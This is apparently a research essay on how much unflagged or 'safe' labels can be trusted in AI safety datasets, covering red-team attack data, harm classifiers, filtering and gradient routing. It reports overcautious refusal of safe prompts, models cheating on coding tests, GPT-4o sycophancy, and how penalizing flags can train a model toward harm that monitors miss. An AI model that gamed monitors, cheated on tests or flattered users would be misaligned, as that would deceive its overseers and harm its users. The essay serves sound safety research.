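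It did so by using a side effect of class balance. Training on twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones, instead of equal numbers, made the classifier more permissive, and some borderline texts changed from unsafe to safe. The formula for a uniform weight predicts this, because doubling the number of safe examples has the same effect as doubling the weight on each, which halves the odds of "unsafe". A text then needs an original score of 0.67, instead of 0.5, to be classified as unsafe.

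The team split its data in half and trained two kinds of model on each half, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones. These models then labeled the other half, and any text on which they disagreed became controversial. (The paper says that the models with extra safe examples were the stricter ones, which contradicts its own finding and is probably a mix-up. The labels don't depend on it, because only disagreement counts.)

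If the models differ only in their balance, this procedure picks out texts with middling scores. If one model is trained on twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones, and the other on the reverse, the controversial texts would be those that a model trained on equal numbers scores between 0.33 and 0.67. A text can score in that range because people disagree about whether it is harmful, as they might about a threat in a violent story, or because the model lacks the information to classify it, such as which drug doses are correct.

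The published results offer some support for the first reading. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. On prompts from the Aegis benchmark, the largest model's F1 was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. One would expect this reversal if the benchmarks drew the line in different places and the controversial label captured the texts in between. But a benchmark with a larger share of harmful prompts would also favor strict mode if the label marked only the model's uncertainty, so the scores don't settle the question.

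The choice of mode seems to matter less for model outputs than for prompts. The smallest model's two modes differed by at most 2.4 points on each of seven sets of responses. For prompts, the largest model's headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode on each benchmark. Either mode alone would average about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing classifier. A developer needs to know which policy applies to get the advertised benefit of the third label.

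Having several reviewers independently judge a sample of controversial texts would help separate the two explanations. If reviewers with the full context and the same policy agree on a text, the classifier was missing information, and their verdict can replace the label. If they remain divided, someone has to decide what the policy should say about that text. The reviews would not find politely worded fraud that both models classify as safe with high confidence, because texts are labeled controversial only when the models disagree.

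## Unflagged exchanges in red-team datasets

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model produce harmful outputs so that its developer can fix the weaknesses they find. The resulting datasets usually contain far more harm than ordinary traffic does. When the attackers are people, at least the attacker has read each exchange closely, so a missing flag usually means that someone rated the attack a failure.

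Red-team attackers judge whether their attempt worked, which isn't the same as checking a text against a policy. A failed attack therefore seems close, but not equivalent, to an output that a reviewer passed. A reviewer's pass is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence that an unflagged output is harmless.

### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic built a public dataset of 38,961 attacks on an AI assistant. From November 2021 to June 2022, a group of 324 crowdworkers in the United States tried to get the assistant to "say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They chose their own topics, one per attack, and rated their success from 0 to 4 after each conversation. The ratings clustered at both ends of the scale, and workers reported success about 35 percent of the time.

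To see whether other people would agree with the attackers' ratings, the researchers had three reviewers rate a random sample of 1,000 attacks, 500 on each of two models. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa among the four raters of each attack (the attacker and the three reviewers) was 0.32 on the full scale and 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as successes and the rest as failures.

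A kappa of 0.49 means that many "failures" are disputed. If raters call a share p of attacks successful, and one rater calls an attack a failure, the chance that another rater calls it a success is

p(1 − κ) = 0.35 × 0.51 ≈ 18 percent,

assuming that the overall success rate of 35 percent also holds for the sample. A developer who labeled every failed attack acceptable would therefore contradict a second rater on almost one failure in five. By comparison, 1.4 percent of the unflagged outputs in the example log are harmful. Disagreement isn't proof of error, but it shows how much less a failed attack tells a developer than a clear verdict under a written policy would.

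The reviewers agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.55) somewhat more than they agreed with the attackers (an inferred kappa of roughly 0.43). The public dataset gives the attacker's rating for every attack. Its documentation lists topic tags for the 1,000 reviewed attacks, but no reviewer ratings that a developer could use instead.

Raters may also have lacked the knowledge to judge some attacks. Ganguli and colleagues note that judging whether instructions for making a drug are harmful requires some knowledge of chemistry, and the researchers didn't know which raters had it. A rater without that knowledge could mark useless instructions as a success or accurate ones as a failure.

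About 50 workers produced about 80 percent of the attacks, or more than 600 each on average. One person's idea of success could therefore determine hundreds of labels. Some workers saved time by reusing a template, such as asking for an insulting term for one group after another. The researchers checked that differences between workers didn't explain their main results about which models were easier to attack. If a developer uses the data to train a harm classifier, a random split would put near-copies of the same attack in both the training and test sets. The dataset includes an anonymous number for each worker, so the developer can avoid this by keeping all of a worker's attacks in the same set.

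The workers also left out whole subjects. The models had been trained on some Python code, but the researchers saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs, so if a developer finds no flagged malware in these conversations, it is because nobody asked for any. Anthropic's own staff had also found successful kinds of attack that don't appear in the dataset.

### The less harmful of two replies

At each turn of the conversation, the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. Anthropic let the workers decide what "harmful" meant. It used their choices to train a preference model, which scores replies for harmlessness.

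The reply that the worker didn't pick may look like an unflagged output, but the worker judged only that it was less harmful than the other. Both replies could be fine, or both could be dangerous. A preference model trained on such choices has the same limitation. In the usual design, it gives each reply a score s, and the predicted chance that people will find reply A less harmful than reply B is

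1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave them unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't determine which score separates acceptable replies from harmful ones. In Anthropic's dataset, the lowest score in each conversation was typically around zero, but zero has no special meaning on this scale. To set a threshold, a developer needs some replies that people have judged individually.

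In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) provide judgments of this kind for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, whose "harmless" portion contains comparisons collected in the same way. They took a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 conversations that workers had chosen as less harmful and sorted this sample into three groups.

| Preferred conversation | Share |
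|---|---|
| Harmful, and preferred only because the alternative was worse | 43.7% |
| Harmless because the model failed, for example by writing nonsense or misunderstanding the question | 44.5% |
| Acceptable, with a refusal or a helpful explanation of the harm | 11.8% |

At the sample's rate, a developer who labeled all the preferred conversations harmless would mislabel about 18,000 of them. The true number could be lower. The researchers sorted the conversations themselves and read each one only once. Their harmful group included explicit answers to some innocent questions, such as what the assistant would write with alphabet soup. But even if half of the "harmful" verdicts were too strict, more than a fifth of the preferred conversations would still be harmful.

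The failed replies are correct examples of harmless text for a classifier, but an assistant trained to prefer them may learn to give similar replies. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models with little earlier safety training on the dataset. One of them, GPT-2 Large, then refused 34 percent of safe test prompts and 61 percent of unsafe ones. A version trained only on the "helpful" portion refused about 0.1 percent of the unsafe prompts. After training on the dataset, GPT-2 Large used the word "sorry" in 20 percent of its outputs, up from 0.1 percent, often because it claimed not to understand the question. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so their refusal rates probably include some of these failures.

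GPT-2's refusal rate for safe prompts also varied widely with the group mentioned. It was 92 percent for African Americans and 20 percent for older people. Terms for some groups, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", were more common in the "harmless" portion, where workers tried to provoke the assistant. When the researchers removed conversations whose prompts named any of 50 groups, the model refused fewer safe prompts about almost every group. Workers had compared pairs of replies without objecting to the groups' names, but the model seems to have learned to treat the names as signs of harm.

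### How the evaluator changes what counts as harmless

Many later studies use software to decide whether an attack succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model doing the evaluation.

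The researchers then tested how much the choice of evaluator matters. They ran two automated attacks on two of Meta's Llama models, using 520 harmful requests, and applied eight evaluators to the same responses. For one of the attacks, the paper's first author also labeled all 1,040 responses using a written rule and found 48 harmful ones, a prevalence of 4.6 percent. If these human labels are taken as correct, the published counts are enough to calculate coverage and the residual harm rate for four of the evaluators.

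| Evaluator | Responses counted as harmful | Harmful responses missed | Coverage | Residual harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 3 | 94% | 0.3% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 68 | 7 | 85% | 0.7% |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 21 | 56% | 2.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 35 | 27% | 3.6% |

The chance that a response was harmful fell from 4.6 to 0.3 percent if Llama Guard 3 passed it, but only to 3.6 percent if OpenAI's service did. A dataset that labels both groups "attack failed" mixes strong evidence of harmlessness with very weak evidence.

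The misses were also concentrated in certain kinds of harm. OpenAI's service has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to requests for misinformation. The HarmBench classifier, which checks whether a response is a clear instance of what the attacker requested, missed 16 harmful responses from Llama 3, and 14 of them involved misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews.

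These differences can reverse a study's conclusion. According to the human labels, the attack worked about equally well on Llama 2 (4.2 percent) and Llama 3 (5.0 percent). The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look weaker, with rates of 4.4 percent for Llama 2 and 1.9 percent for Llama 3, although that gap was not significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's service made Llama 3 look weaker, with rates of 3.5 percent for Llama 2 and 7.7 percent for Llama 3. Much of that gap came from false alarms, because the service examined each response on its own and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons.

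The cutoff for counting a response as harmful affects the success rate even with a single evaluator. One language-model judge rated every response from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as harmful gave a success rate of 4.6 percent, while counting only ratings of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3 percent. The stricter cutoff reclassified about 34 of the 1,040 responses as harmless. Another judge, with a scale from 0 to 10, gave mostly extreme scores, so changing the cutoff barely affected its results.

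Disagreement between evaluators can help a developer decide which responses to review. All eight evaluators left 918 responses unflagged. At most 3 of these were harmful according to the human labels, since Llama Guard 3 missed only 3 harmful responses. The evaluators disagreed about 112 responses, of which 39 were harmful. A developer who reviewed only those 112 would find four fifths of the harmful responses while reading about a tenth of the dataset.

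This result depends on labels from one person, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the annotator couldn't always verify a claim, for example about the history of an unfamiliar country. It also depends on the labeling rule. For weapons and hacking, a response counted as harmful if the model gave any steps, even ones that wouldn't work, whereas fake news had to be plausible enough to cause harm. Under a different rule, some of the 918 unanimous passes could count as harmful.

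### When every refusal counts as harmless

Red-team researchers often treat a refusal as proof that the attack failed and the response is harmless. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined how closely refusal labels match harmlessness labels in two datasets used to train safety classifiers: WildGuardMix, which Dinută and colleagues used to test semi-supervised learning, and GR-Train. The table covers only responses to harmful prompts.

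| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal labeled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal labeled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance labeled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance labeled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled harmless. These refusals aren't typical and their labels aren't perfect, so the rule of three can't be used to conclude that less than 0.03 percent of refusals are harmful.

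Most of the responses in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) came from sending each prompt to several language models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then labeled the results, and the researchers recategorized any that didn't match the intended labels. Responses written on instruction are likely to be more clearly refusals or compliance than those of a deployed assistant, which may answer part of a question before declining the rest. The labels also contain errors. In a check of 500 items, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 95 percent of refusal labels, but on only 82 percent of labels for harmful responses.

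In other cases, harmful exchanges do contain refusals. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the search for refusal phrases missed 7 of the 48 harmful responses because each of those 7 contained such a phrase. Ganguli and colleagues show a conversation in which the assistant helped with a harmful request for several turns before it refused, so a developer who looked only at the last reply would call that attack a failure.

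Treating refusals as harmless works well as a rough rule, since only 0.6 percent of refusals in GR-Train are labeled harmful. Treating all non-refusals as harmful is much less reliable. In WildGuardMix, 22 percent of the responses that complied with a harmful prompt are labeled harmless, perhaps because the model gave a vague or innocent answer.

The larger risk comes from training on data in which the harm and refusal labels match almost perfectly. Feng and colleagues found that safety classifiers can learn to rely on the wording of a refusal instead of judging the content of the response. Classifiers trained on Aegis 2.0 had this problem much less. That dataset includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, some of which explain the harm or offer other help, so fewer of its harmless examples depend on the same few phrases. Developers can also include examples that contain both harm and a refusal,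 and have reviewers label the two separately.

### How well "safe" labels hold up

When annotators have read a text, their label may be more reliable if they called it safe than if they called it unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a classifier that checks users' prompts before a model answers them. Its developers at Astroware AI reviewed 1,420 cases in which the classifier disagreed with the labels in public benchmarks. They found 731 of the labels wrong and 648 right, and left 41 unresolved.

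Nearly all the wrong labels were on prompts marked harmful. The developers rejected 77 percent of the contested "harmful" labels, but only 3 percent of the contested "safe" ones. These percentages imply that there were about 930 contested "harmful" labels and about 490 contested "safe" ones, and that about 15 of the "safe" labels were wrong. The developers attribute this to cautious annotators marking borderline prompts as harmful. If so, a prompt that such an annotator marks safe is probably safe.

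The developers had an interest in the result, because every benchmark label they overturned improved their classifier's score. After the corrections, the smaller version's rate of missed harm fell from 9.5 to 3.1 percent. But overturning "safe" labels would also have helped their score, and they upheld nearly all of those, so their interest doesn't explain why they treated the two kinds of label differently. The written rules they used to judge every prompt may partly explain it. Those rules cover requests for harmful help but not insults or hate speech in general, so a request for 20 ways to say "I hate you" counts as a language exercise. A benchmark that measures toxicity could reasonably count the same request as harmful, so some of the labels they overturned are correct under a different policy.

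The review covered only disagreements, so the 3 percent isn't an estimate of how many "safe" labels are wrong overall. It also looked at labels on prompts, and labeling prompts is a different task from labeling outputs.

*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for outputs. A second automated judge rechecked 400 responses that Llama Guard had labeled. It disputed 26 of the 62 "unsafe" labels (42 percent) but only 13 of the 338 "safe" ones (4 percent). If the second judge was always right, 49 of the responses were harmful, and Llama Guard had labeled 13 of those "safe". Its "safe" labels would then be 96 percent correct, but it would have missed more than a quarter of the harmful responses.

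Human reviewers found even fewer errors in *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 records of AI agents using tools. They changed four labels from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. The reviewers were all graduate students who had researched agent safety, and they followed a shared written guideline, which probably helped. However, they were judging whether the existing label had enough support, and people who see a label first may be more likely to agree with it.

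Other audits have found mistakes among the "safe" labels. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks responses against a written policy, and reports several cases where the system flagged harmful content that human labelers had missed. In one, a model had explained how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs, and the dataset labeled the answer safe. An annotator looking for violence or abuse could easily miss this kind of dangerous medical advice.

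A person or a program examined the text before assigning each of these "safe" labels. The labels' reliability is a reason to trust outputs that someone reviewed and passed, but not outputs that nobody examined.

### What a dataset should record

To interpret an unflagged exchange, a developer needs to know who reviewed it, which harms they were looking for, and what criterion they used.

A developer should know whether the verdict on an exchange came from the attacker, an independent reviewer or a program, and whether any human rater knew enough about the subject to judge it. If a program gave the verdict, Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the model's version, its instructions and the cutoff, and suggest checking the program against a small set of human labels.

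Even within one dataset, WildGuardMix, a "benign" label is much stronger evidence in the test set than on the 944 real user prompts whose label came from OpenAI's moderation service. Some of those prompts may come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where Zheng and colleagues found that an earlier version of the service missed many potentially harmful conversations. For the test set, Rao and colleagues had three people judge each item, let them answer "unsure", and dropped any item on which no two of them agreed.

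Developers will find it harder to work out which harms people looked for. Anthropic's dataset includes each attacker's short description of their plan, so a developer can tell that a worker who rated an attack 0 was trying to get a racist joke, for example. The same conversation might also contain bad medical advice that the worker ignored. Topic tags would make such gaps easier to find, but only 1,000 of the 38,961 attacks have them.

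A dataset should include the definition of harm that raters used and their original scores. Suppose an attacker asks for help with a fraud, gets half of a usable answer and rates the attack 2. If the dataset records every rating below 3 only as a zero, this exchange gets the same label as a flat refusal. With the original score, a developer can treat the exchange as unknown and send it to a reviewer.

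## Training the model itself on text and outputs that no one flagged

A harm classifier trained on wrong labels misjudges some outputs, and the developer can partly correct for this by moving its threshold. An assistant has no such threshold, and fine-tuning it on a harmful output that no one flagged teaches it to imitate that output. In pretraining, when a model learns from a very large body of text, a harmful document can also add to what the model knows. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it.

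Suppose the developer of the example log fine-tunes the assistant on its unflagged outputs. Dropping the 600 flagged ones lowers the share of harmful examples only from 2 to 1.4 percent. It also changes the mix of harms in the training set. If people flag 54 percent of abusive outputs and 6 percent of polite harmful ones, such as fraud advice, then 460 of the 1,000 abusive outputs and 940 of the 1,000 polite harmful ones remain.

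### When a flag is the penalty

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the score drops by one point whenever an output is flagged. If only harmful outputs get flagged, the expected penalty is the chance that an output is harmful times the chance that a harmful output gets flagged. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making harmful outputs less common or by making them less likely to be flagged.

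A model might have two possible answers to the same request. The first has a 50 percent chance of being harmful, and people flag that kind of harm 54 percent of the time, so its expected penalty is 0.27. The second is certain to be harmful, but people flag its kind of harm only 6 percent of the time, so its expected penalty is 0.06. If the two are otherwise equally good, training favors the second. A model that switched from the first answer to the second would get 78 percent fewer flags but do twice as much harm.

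A larger penalty multiplies both numbers, so it doesn't change their order, but random review does. If careful reviewers read a random 1 percent of outputs and deduct 100 points for each harmful one they find, the expected penalties are 0.5 and 1. But 99 outputs in 100 get no verdict, so the score is very noisy.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that penalizing flagged outputs failed to remove unintended behavior when the monitor that flagged them had blind spots.

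Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, tried a reward that counted unchecked outcomes as good. Their agent was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a grid of 25 squares, and the researchers could check only some of the outcomes. The agent lost a point for reaching a ghost when they could check the outcome, and gained a point for reaching a diamond or an unchecked ghost. Because reaching an unchecked ghost earned the same reward as reaching a diamond, the agent did not learn to avoid ghosts in general.

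Treating unchecked outcomes as unknown didn't work either. When Cloud and colleagues discarded the episodes with unchecked outcomes, the agent never learned the task, however long they trained it. It did eventually learn when they discarded a similar share at random. The main obstacle was therefore that the remaining episodes were unrepresentative, like the reviewed outputs in a log, rather than that there were few of them.

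### Filling in missing ratings

A developer can also estimate the missing judgments before training. In 2022, Shi and colleagues built JUICER, a system that did this with user ratings. Crowdworkers had marked about 39,000 chatbot replies as good or bad, and the researchers hid the marks on all but a random 20 percent of the training set. They trained a classifier on the replies that were still marked and used it to judge the rest. A second model then rewrote bad replies into better ones, and they trained the chatbot on the good and rewritten replies.

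The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good replies and on bad ones, was about 75 percent when it was given only the conversation up to the reply, and about 95 percent when it was also given the user's next message. But crowdworkers had to explain what was wrong after every bad reply, so the next message made bad replies easy to identify. On 923 replies from the public version of BlenderBot 3, where users could choose whether to complain, balanced accuracy was 56.6 percent without the next message and 59.7 percent with it, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The classifier hadn't been trained on those conversations, which probably accounts for some of the drop.

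The final chatbot did improve.

| Training | Replies that crowdworkers judged good | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 33.2% | 3.09 |
| Human-written corrections only | 39.4% | 2.89 |
| JUICER | 41.9% | 3.06 |
| JUICER, also learning from bad replies | 45.5% | 3.34 |

The best version came close to the 47.0 percent that Shi and colleagues reached when they used all the marks. However, the classifier was more useful for finding bad replies to rewrite than for confirming good ones, and the unmarked replies it judged good seem to have contributed little. A version trained on those replies but not on the rewritten ones was about as close to human-written reference replies as the version trained only on human-written corrections. The first scored 15.7, 15.8 and 17.9 on three sets of test conversations, and the second scored 16.2, 15.6 and 17.9.

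JUICER's classifier predicts user satisfaction, which is a poor guide to harm when the user wanted the harmful answer. It would probably label such an answer good, and the chatbot would then learn from it.

In their study of developers at Google, Nam and colleagues applied the unknown convention to user reactions by giving human raters a "Cannot Judge" label, so raters didn't have to call every message good or bad. The instructions included this label for cases such as a user pasting in a new error message without comment or changing the subject. Raters also used it when about three minutes of reading hadn't settled the question.

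The language model that scored the messages rated about 75 percent of all turns neutral and only 8 percent positive or negative. If a developer counted the neutral turns as signs of satisfaction, the share of turns with a label would rise from 8 to 83 percent, and more than nine tenths of the labels would be "good". Nearly all of those "good" labels would be based only on the absence of a complaint.

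The other 17 percent of turns opened a conversation, so they weren't reactions to an earlier answer. Each conversation also ends with an answer that gets no reaction, so about 17 percent of the assistant's answers had no next message to learn from. A missing reply doesn't show whether the user solved the problem or gave up. Even when there was a next message, the automatic label matched the human one only 75 percent of the time. Nam and colleagues present their method mainly as a way to find conversations worth reading, and the neutral ones don't need a label for that purpose.

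### User ratings and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

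OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It still considers ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. Users are unlikely to flag flattery that encourages a bad decision, because they enjoy it. It is unclear how much of the problem the ratings caused, because the same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

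The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the model with a small number of users and got good results, but it looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which all depend on what users like. A detector that copies past flags scores perfectly against those flags for much the same reason. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the model even though some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

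OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That could help with advice that users come to regret, but it wouldn't help with harm to other people, which a user may never regret.

### Training text that passes a filter

Before pretraining, developers often run a classifier over the text and remove whatever scores above a threshold. They treat the rest as acceptable and train the model on all of it, so a harmful document that the filter missed influences the model as much as it would have without a filter.

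Documents that are otherwise fine can also contain harmful passages. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, a few of which quoted short pieces of French, and the model picked up some basic French. The English label was correct for each document as a whole but not for every word in it.

This is one reason to filter individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford tested both approaches with medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

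They then flipped some of the filter's labels at random. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, while further increases had less and less effect. They could compensate by lowering the filter's threshold to catch almost all medical text, but this also removed a lot of other text. Large enough models could still learn general subjects from what remained, though every model lost some general ability.

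A cautious filter can remove a lot of harmless data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98 percent of hazardous biology content. More than half of what it picked out was harmless, and using it meant removing over 8 percent of the training data.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse. A much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

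Another approach, called suppression, trains the model against the harmful text that a classifier finds. *DETER* (2026) tests this on medical text and notes that classifier errors leave missed documents in ordinary training and can put harmless documents among those the model trains against. At the largest scale tested, a filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, while a model trained with suppression needed 2.09 million. The paper doesn't vary classifier quality, so it doesn't show how quickly this advantage would shrink as more harmful text went unlabeled.

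### Keeping harmful knowledge in a removable part

Shilov and colleagues keep unlabeled text in the training data and treat it as unknown. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves a small part of the model for harmful knowledge and deletes that part after training. It builds on gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced to control which parts of a model learn from which examples.

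Training normally computes a gradient, which gives how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error, and then updates all the parameters. R denotes the removable parameters, and M denotes the rest. Each kind of text is treated differently.

| Text | Parameters that make the prediction | Parameters that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled harmful | M and R | R only |
| Labeled safe | M, with R set to zero | M only |
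| Unlabeled | M and R | M and R |

For text labeled harmful, the method computes the whole gradient, then sets the entries for M to zero so only R learns from that text. Training on text labeled safe teaches M to work without R. The model trains on unlabeled text in the usual way. After training, the developer sets R to zero and deploys M.

This makes it risky to label unreviewed text safe. A harmful document in the safe group updates only M, the part that the developer keeps, whereas one in the unlabeled group can also update R. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda on these methods, likewise warns that training with the removable part switched off needs care when labels are imperfect. A developer should reserve the safe group for text that a reviewer or a very sensitive filter has cleared, and leave everything else unlabeled.

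M could still learn from unlabeled harmful text. Cloud and colleagues suggest that R limits this through an effect they call absorption. Once R has learned from labeled harmful text, it also helps predict similar unlabeled text, which reduces the prediction error and leaves less for M to learn.

Shilov and colleagues found some support for this when they measured how strongly different texts changed each part of a trained model. Unlabeled harmful text changed R much more than harmless text did. But it changed M about as much as harmless text did, so the size of the updates can't fully explain why M learned so little about the harmful subject. In exploratory tests, Ward and colleagues didn't find a strong separation between the parts, and they describe their evidence for absorption as weak.

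### Spanish stories and Wikipedia

In their first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish represented harmful knowledge. They first labeled all the Spanish stories harmful and a quarter of the English ones safe, and left the other English stories unlabeled. They then moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabeled group.

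With filtering, even a few missed stories noticeably improved the model's Spanish. With Selective Gradient Masking, its Spanish improved much more slowly as the unlabeled share grew. To measure the difference, the researchers defined

leakage = Spanish text that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabeled Spanish text.

When 20 percent of the Spanish was unlabeled, the model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, but its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Leakage, the ratio of the second number to the first, was therefore about 0.007. It stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 for unlabeled shares of up to 40 percent. For a filter, leakage is 1, because the model learns normally from all the text the filter lets through.

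Multiplying leakage by the share of harmful text that went unlabeled gives the miss rate of an equally effective filter. On this task, leakage was at most 0.02 with 40 percent of the Spanish text unlabeled, so a labeler that missed 40 percent of the harmful text could do as well as a filter that missed 0.8 percent or less.

The task was easy, though. The researchers chose which Spanish stories to leave unlabeled regardless of content, so the labeled stories were representative of the unlabeled ones. Spanish is easy to tell from English, and it made up about 60 percent of the training text, far more than the harmful share of any ordinary log. Removing Spanish also made the model's English worse. With 1 percent of the Spanish unlabeled, its English was only about as good as a filtered model's 80 percent of the way through training.

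The second experiment used more realistic labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so an article about medicine or chemistry could contain biology without a biology label. They put a random 10 percent of the articles not labeled biology in the safe group and left the rest unlabeled.

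They compared the method with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. The table shows how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to match each result. A negative number means it would need more.

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective Gradient Masking |
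|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Related subjects | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

An unfiltered model could match the weakly filtered model's knowledge of biology with 5 percent of the training compute, but would need only 1 percent to match the model trained with Selective Gradient Masking. The new method therefore removed more biology than either filter. It damaged knowledge of related subjects less than the strict filter did, but much more than the weak one. Its general knowledge was also equivalent to that of a model trained with 5 or 6 percent less compute (the paper gives both figures), whereas the filtered models improved because all their training went to the remaining subjects. Shilov and colleagues argue that their method still offers the better trade-off, since it removed more biology than either filter at any given level of other knowledge.

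They also tested how easily someone could teach the models biology again, by measuring how much biology text it took to bring each one to the level of an unfiltered model. The new model and the strictly filtered one each needed 92 million tokens, and the weakly filtered one needed 85 million. A model that had learned biology and then undergone a standard unlearning procedure needed only 13 million. By this test, routing worked about as well as filtering.

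These models are tiny by current standards, and the experiments measured how well they predict text, not whether they could help someone do harm. In the Spanish experiment, though, leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the general approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They found evidence that a single model with several removable modules can approximate several models, each trained with a different category of dangerous text filtered out. They call the work preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, hasn't applied it to its production models.

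### Routing a model's own outputs

Ward and colleagues used routing to fine-tune Qwen3-32B on records of other models doing coding tasks. In half of the records, the model had cheated by passing the tests without doing the task as intended. The researchers labeled only a random 20 percent of the cheating records. Filtering out the labeled records would have lowered the share of cheating records only from 50 to 44 percent.

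With routing, records labeled as cheating updated only a removable part of the model, while unlabeled records updated both parts. The researchers switched off the removable part when training on a random 1 percent of the unlabeled records, some of which contained cheating. They considered this acceptable in fine-tuning, where the examples are fixed, but warned that in reinforcement learning such mistakes could reinforce themselves.

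Each model was instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks. The model trained with routing never cheated. The original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated about 30 percent of the time, and a model with a removable part but no routing cheated about 80 percent of the time. Routing therefore had a large effect, although a model that ignores an instruction to cheat is also failing to do what the user asked.

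Without that instruction, the advantage mostly disappeared. The model trained with routing cheated on fewer than about 5 percent of tasks, but so did most of the others. These included the model trained without routing, which also solved more tasks correctly. Only two methods did worse, and one of them was simple filtering of the labeled records. Each result comes from a single training run.

Ward and colleagues point out that they chose the labeled records at random, whereas real labeling errors depend on context. Their method can fail if what the removable part learns from detected cases doesn't carry over to undetected ones. Removing that part can also remove useful abilities, because unflagged good outputs update it too.

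Cloud and colleagues found some evidence that routing can affect more than the labeled examples. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a removable part. They deleted that part, repaired the general damage with a little ordinary training, and then briefly tried to teach the model virology again. Its prediction error on virology text was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 higher on ordinary web text. The gap was almost as large when they excluded the 20 tokens from the measurement.

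Texts about viruses share much of their vocabulary and subject matter, so a removable part of the model that learns from some of them is likely to help predict others. Abusive outputs and polite fraud advice have much less in common. If nearly all the flagged examples are abusive, the removable part may learn little that helps it predict fraud advice, and the rest of the model would then learn to give such advice from the unflagged outputs, much as it would in ordinary training.
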